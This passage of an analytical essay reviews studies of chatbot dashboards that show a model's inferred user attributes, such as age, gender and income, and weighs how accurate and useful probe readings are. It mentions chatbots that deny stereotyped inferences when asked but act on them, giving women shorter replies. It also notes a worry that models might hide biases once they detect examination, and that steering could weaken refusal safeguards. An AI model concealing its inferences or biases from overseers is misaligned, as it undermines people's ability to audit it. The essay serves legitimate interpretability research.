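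But 78% is hard to interpret for this group. If every participant had been a college-educated adult, a program that ignored the conversation, labeled everyone a college-educated adult and guessed gender at random would have averaged 83%, with age and education always right and gender right half the time. The actual group was probably not quite that uniform, so the program would have done somewhat worse. Still, the figure doesn't show that the probes were detecting much about individuals. A study with children, retired people and people who left school early would be a far better test. It would also matter more, since Viégas and Wattenberg hope dashboards will protect vulnerable users.

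The 78% figure covers age, gender and education, but not socioeconomic status. Socioeconomic status was behind the flight and the Maldives trip, the most striking examples of the chatbot treating people differently.

Over all turns, the readings were also right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). With 19 people, a few odd conversations could account for much of that difference, but it's in the direction Viégas's experience in Portuguese would suggest. If the difference is real, women would have to correct the dashboard more often, and would have less reason to trust the readings they didn't correct.

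The dashboard can show a wrong attribute for two reasons. The chatbot may represent a 30-year-old as a teenager, and the dashboard accurately shows that error. Or the chatbot may represent the age correctly, or not at all, and the probe has misread the activations. The study compared the readings with participants' real attributes, so it can't separate these cases. Users can't tell them apart either, so they may "correct" a probe's misreading by changing the internal state of a chatbot that hadn't made an error.

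### What the participants made of it

Participants liked having the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to see the User Model at 6.11 on average and their wish to control it at 6.00. Seven of the 19 said the chatbot felt more transparent, and 11 enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future.

Five participants felt some discomfort about the profiling that the dashboard revealed. One disliked the thought that "AI is analyzing who I am behind the screen", and another worried that the chatbot would end up knowing far more than the four attributes. This second worry was partly a reason to have the dashboard, since without it, the participant said, "you wouldn't know". A third thought that if a User Model was going to exist anyway, users should be able to see and adjust it.

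The study was small and run by the people who built the system. Participants may have rated the prototype generously because its makers had just shown it to them, or because it was new. Everyone tried all three versions, so practice and novelty could also have affected how the later ones felt, and participants who had seen the dashboard could no longer judge the ordinary chatbot without comparing the two. These problems don't make it likely that participants disliked the system, but the 6.11 rating doesn't show whether they would still look at the dashboard after a month.

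Participants trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate. But their trust often fell when they changed a setting and found stereotyped answers, such as shorter and less detailed replies to women than to men. In their slides, Viégas and Wattenberg say that people became "wiser and more distrustful".

Losing trust in a chatbot that gives women worse answers is sensible, and it's the study's best evidence that a dashboard can correct misplaced trust. The rise in trust is more worrying. Guessing your age correctly doesn't make a chatbot more reliable about flights, and a company could gain trust through accurate profiling without improving its answers. The researchers didn't measure whether people's trust was calibrated, which would have required giving them a mix of true and false answers, with and without the dashboard, and recording which ones they believed. The claim about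 trust therefore remains mostly untested.

The evidence for the claim about hidden tailoring was stronger. Participants weren't experts, but they looked for bias and found their own examples. One question in the slides is whether this is a "chance to democratize audits", which seems a fair question to raise after 19 people and about an hour of chatting. But participants saw the behavior of a steered model, and a strong push at ten layers may move the activations further than any real conversation would, which could exaggerate a bias or even create one. Researchers could check by leaving the activations alone and having users state their gender or income in the chat. If the replies to women were still shorter, participants would have found a bias that affects people who never touch the controls.

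The evidence on control is mixed. The controls changed the answers, and participants reported a greater sense of control, but the study didn't establish whether they ended up with better outfits, trips or exercise plans. One participant also said it might be "a little bit discomforting" for a person with low socioeconomic status to set that control to low themselves. The sample was highly educated, so almost none of the participants could say from experience how that would feel.

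## Whether the readings are accurate and whether seeing them helps

A dashboard should show how the chatbot represents the user, so if the chatbot represents a woman as a man, the accurate reading is "male". Researchers call this representation the model's "belief" about the user, but they mean only something inside the model that shapes its answers.

Chatbots do seem to hold information about their users that can be read. Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for user attributes in several open-weight chatbots, which they reported in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper from Viégas and Wattenberg's group. It is harder to tell whether a given reading matches what the chatbot believes about the user.

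### Finding out what a model believes

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce infer a model's beliefs about users from its behavior, since no survey records those beliefs. They continue a conversation with a question such as where to renew a driver's license. If the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has made an assumption about the user's nationality. A second model judges what assumption each reply reflects, and the team averages the results.

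Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder, itself a language model, to answer open-ended questions about the user from the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested it on real conversations with people who had also filled in a demographic survey. The decoder's reading of gender matched the survey 61% of the time and Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so some of the decoder's apparent mistakes were probably accurate readings of Llama's own mistakes. When Llama was asked directly, its answers matched the survey only 56% of the time. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later Transluce paper, reports that a more general decoder also recovers user attributes accurately.

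But the belief a model reveals about its user depends on how one asks. When Choi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write a third-person story about the user, much as Viégas and Wattenberg suggest, the character was almost always female. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, published in September 2026, found that the default user of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. The two teams used different conversations and methods, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The model may just have tendencies that different tasks bring out, rather than a single belief about gender that a dial could show.

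On the real conversations, Choi and colleagues found only two follow-up requests that didn't heavily bias the answer, one for a Wikipedia-style biography box and one for an obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two models. The researchers couldn't run the same check for age or employment.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar text

Viégas and Wattenberg helped document a related problem years before they proposed dashboards. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, by finding the ten sentences in a large set that activated each one most. With questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of songs. With Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that start with a date. Sentences from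 novels suggested a third meaning.

The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. They also tested directions chosen at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. Random directions therefore looked just as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets.

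A probe is less prone to this mistake because its designers choose the concept in advance and train it on labeled examples. But it can still learn a direction that matches the concept only in text like its training examples. The Belief Self-Distillation researchers tested this in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of probes on prompts with an explicit cue, such as "Hi! I don't have much money," followed by an unrelated task, then tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on conversations without added cues.

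Their own method starts from the conversations. It has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, varying the wording and order, and average its answers.
2. They record the activations *h* at the end of the conversation and compress these 4,096 numbers into 128, using a learned matrix *A*: *v* = *Ah*.
3. They put the same questions to a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, and add *Bv* to its activations, where *B* is another learned matrix.
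4. They adjust *A* and *B* until the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible.

The second copy receives only the 128 numbers, so they must encode whatever the model has inferred about the user. The researchers can then train probes on those numbers, or on the original activations with the model's own answers as labels.

The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.34. Each range covers the three models.

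| What the probe learned from | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Model's beliefs, all activations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Model's beliefs, 128 numbers | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

Probes trained on explicit cues did barely better than chance on the natural conversations. A dashboard tested only on examples like its training data may therefore be inaccurate in real use. TalkTuner's probes might do better, since its role-played chats are more varied than a single planted sentence, but nobody has tested them this way.

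The comparison somewhat favors the new method because its probes were trained on the same kind of conversation, with the same kind of label, as the test used. Calling the collection "natural" is also generous, because more than half of it is adversarial prompts added to cover hostile users. The labels are the model's answers to questions about the user, so the method could miss an assumption that affects the model's advice but not those answers.

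### Stereotypes

Such gaps between answers and advice do occur. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. In some, the simulated user gave no personal details but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people stereotypically associate with one group. The researchers ran the conversations through three open-weight models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI.

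The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked outright for the user's race or gender, but their activations suggested a different answer. In Google's Gemma 2, the probe's reading was "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. This supports Viégas and Wattenberg's view that asking a chatbot about its assumptions isn't enough.

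The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on explicit introductions, the kind of cue that transferred poorly in the later study. But there was similar evidence in the models' writing, which can be read without a probe. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama 3.1 wrote a story in which the user visited a festival of "my culture" and found Korean street food and K-pop.

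Telling the model your gender doesn't always fix this. In other conversations, the simulated user stated a gender at the start and then discussed interests stereotypical of another. The probes indicated that Llama 3.1 assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A dashboard could be useful to such a user, who has already told the chatbot their gender and would assume it had that right.

### Whether unstable readings are worth showing

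Viégas and Wattenberg reply to doubts about accuracy by arguing that a shaky reading is itself informative. The neutral conversations in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study offer a small test of this, because those users revealed nothing about themselves. For most attributes, Gemma's readings became more random as the conversation continued, and anyone watching them change would correctly conclude that the model had little evidence. For age, however, both Gemma and Llama settled on "child" with no evidence, and that reading would have looked trustworthy because it was steady.

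Neuron 221 would have misled people in the same way. Its apparent meaning changed only when the researchers switched to another kind of text, and a person who uses a chatbot only for tax questions may never make that switch. The pair's reply therefore applies to errors that fluctuate, but a user can't assume that a steady dial is accurate.

Some of the instability may also come from the model rather than the probe. When the Belief Self-Distillation researchers reworded and reordered their questions, a model gave its most common answer only 72% to 78% of the time, averaged over attributes. A flickering dial might therefore accurately show that the model has no settled belief. Designers could help users by running two probes trained on different kinds of conversation and graying out the dial whenever the probes disagree.

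### Correcting a reading

To change a belief with Belief Self-Distillation, the researchers average *v* over conversations with users the model takes to be male, and do the same for users it takes to be female. They then add the difference between the two averages to the activations through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answers about the user as intended 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same procedure on the raw activations. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, where the rates were 51% compared with 38%, and 44% compared with 21%.

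The method had learned to control answers to this same type of multiple-choice question, which gave it an advantage over the other method. It also changed a story's protagonist and a film recommendation, but these are single examples of its effect on other tasks. The researchers also found that a model's estimate of the user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request, so giving users control over that estimate could weaken the model's safeguards.

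The other problem is that changing one attribute can change others. In Llama, it flipped each of the others 37% of the time on average. With 12 other attributes, that means more than four changes the user didn't ask for. A woman who corrects "male" might unknowingly change what the model infers about her income or politics. Some of these changes may reflect real correlations, such as the one between education and income, but she couldn't tell which to undo unless the dashboard showed all of them.

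Neplenbroek and colleagues had more success with a simpler correction. When a user had stated an identity and stereotyped topics had shifted the model's inference away from it, steering restored the stated identity in at least 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. But when they steered toward "no information", the models' stories and recommendations often mentioned the stereotyped group even more. Someone who dislikes being profiled might well want a control that stops the model from guessing, but so far that seems harder to build than one that sets a specific identity, such as "female".

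### Whether people do better with a display

An accurate dashboard could still be useless if people don't act on it. The most direct test is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab that asked 80 people recruited online to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's personality, and then chatted with the bot for ten minutes. Before chatting, about half saw a circular chart of the traits the prompt was likely to produce, such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. The chart described the chatbot, so it was closer to Viégas and Wattenberg's System Model than to the User Model that TalkTuner showed.

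The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. For each trait, the researchers prompted the model to show it and then to show its opposite, and took the difference between the average activations. This gave them a vector *b*. The score for a participant's prompt was

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖,

where *a* is the list of activations at the prompt's last token (a word or piece of a word) and ‖*b*‖ is the length of the vector. A high score means that the activations point strongly in the direction of the trait.

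Participants predicted their chatbots' scores before seeing them, and misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. They expected the chatbots to be more honest (by about 1.1 standard deviations), more encouraging (by about 1.2) and less sycophantic (by about 0.4) than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that users need transparency tools.

That may be right, but the study compared people's guesses with the model's internal scores, not with how the chatbots behaved. The researchers checked those scores against prompts written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Short prompts also got more extreme scores than long ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable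 only for properly punctuated sentences.

The scales didn't match either. Participants rated traits from 0 to 10, while the chart measured each trait against prompts designed to push it as far as possible. Someone who rated their chatbot 8 for empathy and got a score of 0.5 may have been wrong only about the units. The traits also come in opposite pairs, so one misjudgment could count twice, once for "honest" and again for "sycophantic".

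Participants rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05, close to the ratings for TalkTuner. But those who saw the chart wrote about as many versions of their prompt as those who didn't (1.64 against 1.58), ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. The task was short and perhaps too easy, since most sensible prompts for a supportive chatbot would have worked. With about 40 people in each group, the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

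People who had seen the chart did trust their chatbot more after the chat, at 5.60 against 5.13 on the seven-point scale (p = 0.042, an effect of 0.46 standard deviations). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group with the chart had also reported slightly, but not significantly, higher trust before the chat, and the change in trust from before to after didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

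If the display did raise trust, that would be a little worrying. The researchers thought participants had been too optimistic about their chatbots' honesty, so people who understood and believed the chart should, if anything, have trusted the chatbots less. The result looks more like people being reassured by an impressive display than judging the chatbots more accurately.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see how the model weighed each feature, and others saw only its prediction. Seeing the weights helped people work out what the model would predict, but it made them worse at noticing when the prediction was badly wrong. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause. A chatbot dashboard adds a moving panel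 to text that people already have to read and check, so it could easily cause the same problem.

TalkTuner's participants did become more suspicious when they changed a setting and saw a worse answer. The other two studies only displayed numbers, which were scores in the MIT chart and weights in the apartment study. People may learn more from trying another setting than from looking at a number, but no experiment has yet compared the two with the same chatbot.

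### Privacy and access

A display can be worth having even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. In the Berkman Klein Center's account of the 2025 workshop, Viégas asks "what is happening to privacy" if a chatbot is guessing her demographics during an ordinary conversation.

In a 2025 essay for The Atlantic, Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor who directs the center, described a car dealership's AI sales assistant that may end a chat with a firm and accurate estimate of how much the customer is ready to spend. A more accurate estimate is worse for the customer. A dashboard would at least warn the customer, but the dealership could use the same probe to set its price. The Belief Self-Distillation researchers likewise warn that others could use their method to profile people.

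Zittrain proposes that we ask or require companies to share basic information about what their models "believe" about us, and let us correct mistakes. The Berkman Klein Center's *what ai thinks it knows about you* (2025), a notice of his essay, quotes the condition that people can insist that a model "believe" something different only to the extent that its generalizations and stereotyping "can be accurately measured". On current evidence, that condition is hard to meet, and a law requiring companies to display inferred traits might mostly produce readings that look authoritative but are of unknown quality.

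Some workshop participants worried that interfaces often simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them. Others worried that models might start hiding their biases once they detected that they were being examined. Of the participants' proposals, incentives for companies to open their models would help most with Zittrain's condition, because outside researchers need access to the activations to check a company's readings.

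Companies already disclose some of what they infer about users. Viégas and Wattenberg cite Google's "Why This Ad" feature and the music service Pandora, which can describe the features of songs it infers a listener likes. But both rely on categories that people designed, and users generally have to ask for the information.

Chatbots have followed a similar pattern. In 2024 OpenAI let ChatGPT users read and delete saved memories, which are plain-language notes that the system feeds into later conversations. Deleting "is vegetarian" removes that note but doesn't show what the model infers from everything else the user writes. In January 2026 the company also began estimating whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and it lets adults it misclassifies verify their age. This lets them correct one consequential guess, but the correction applies to the account as a whole. A user who has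 proved they are 40 could still get an answer pitched at a teenager, with no explanation on the screen.
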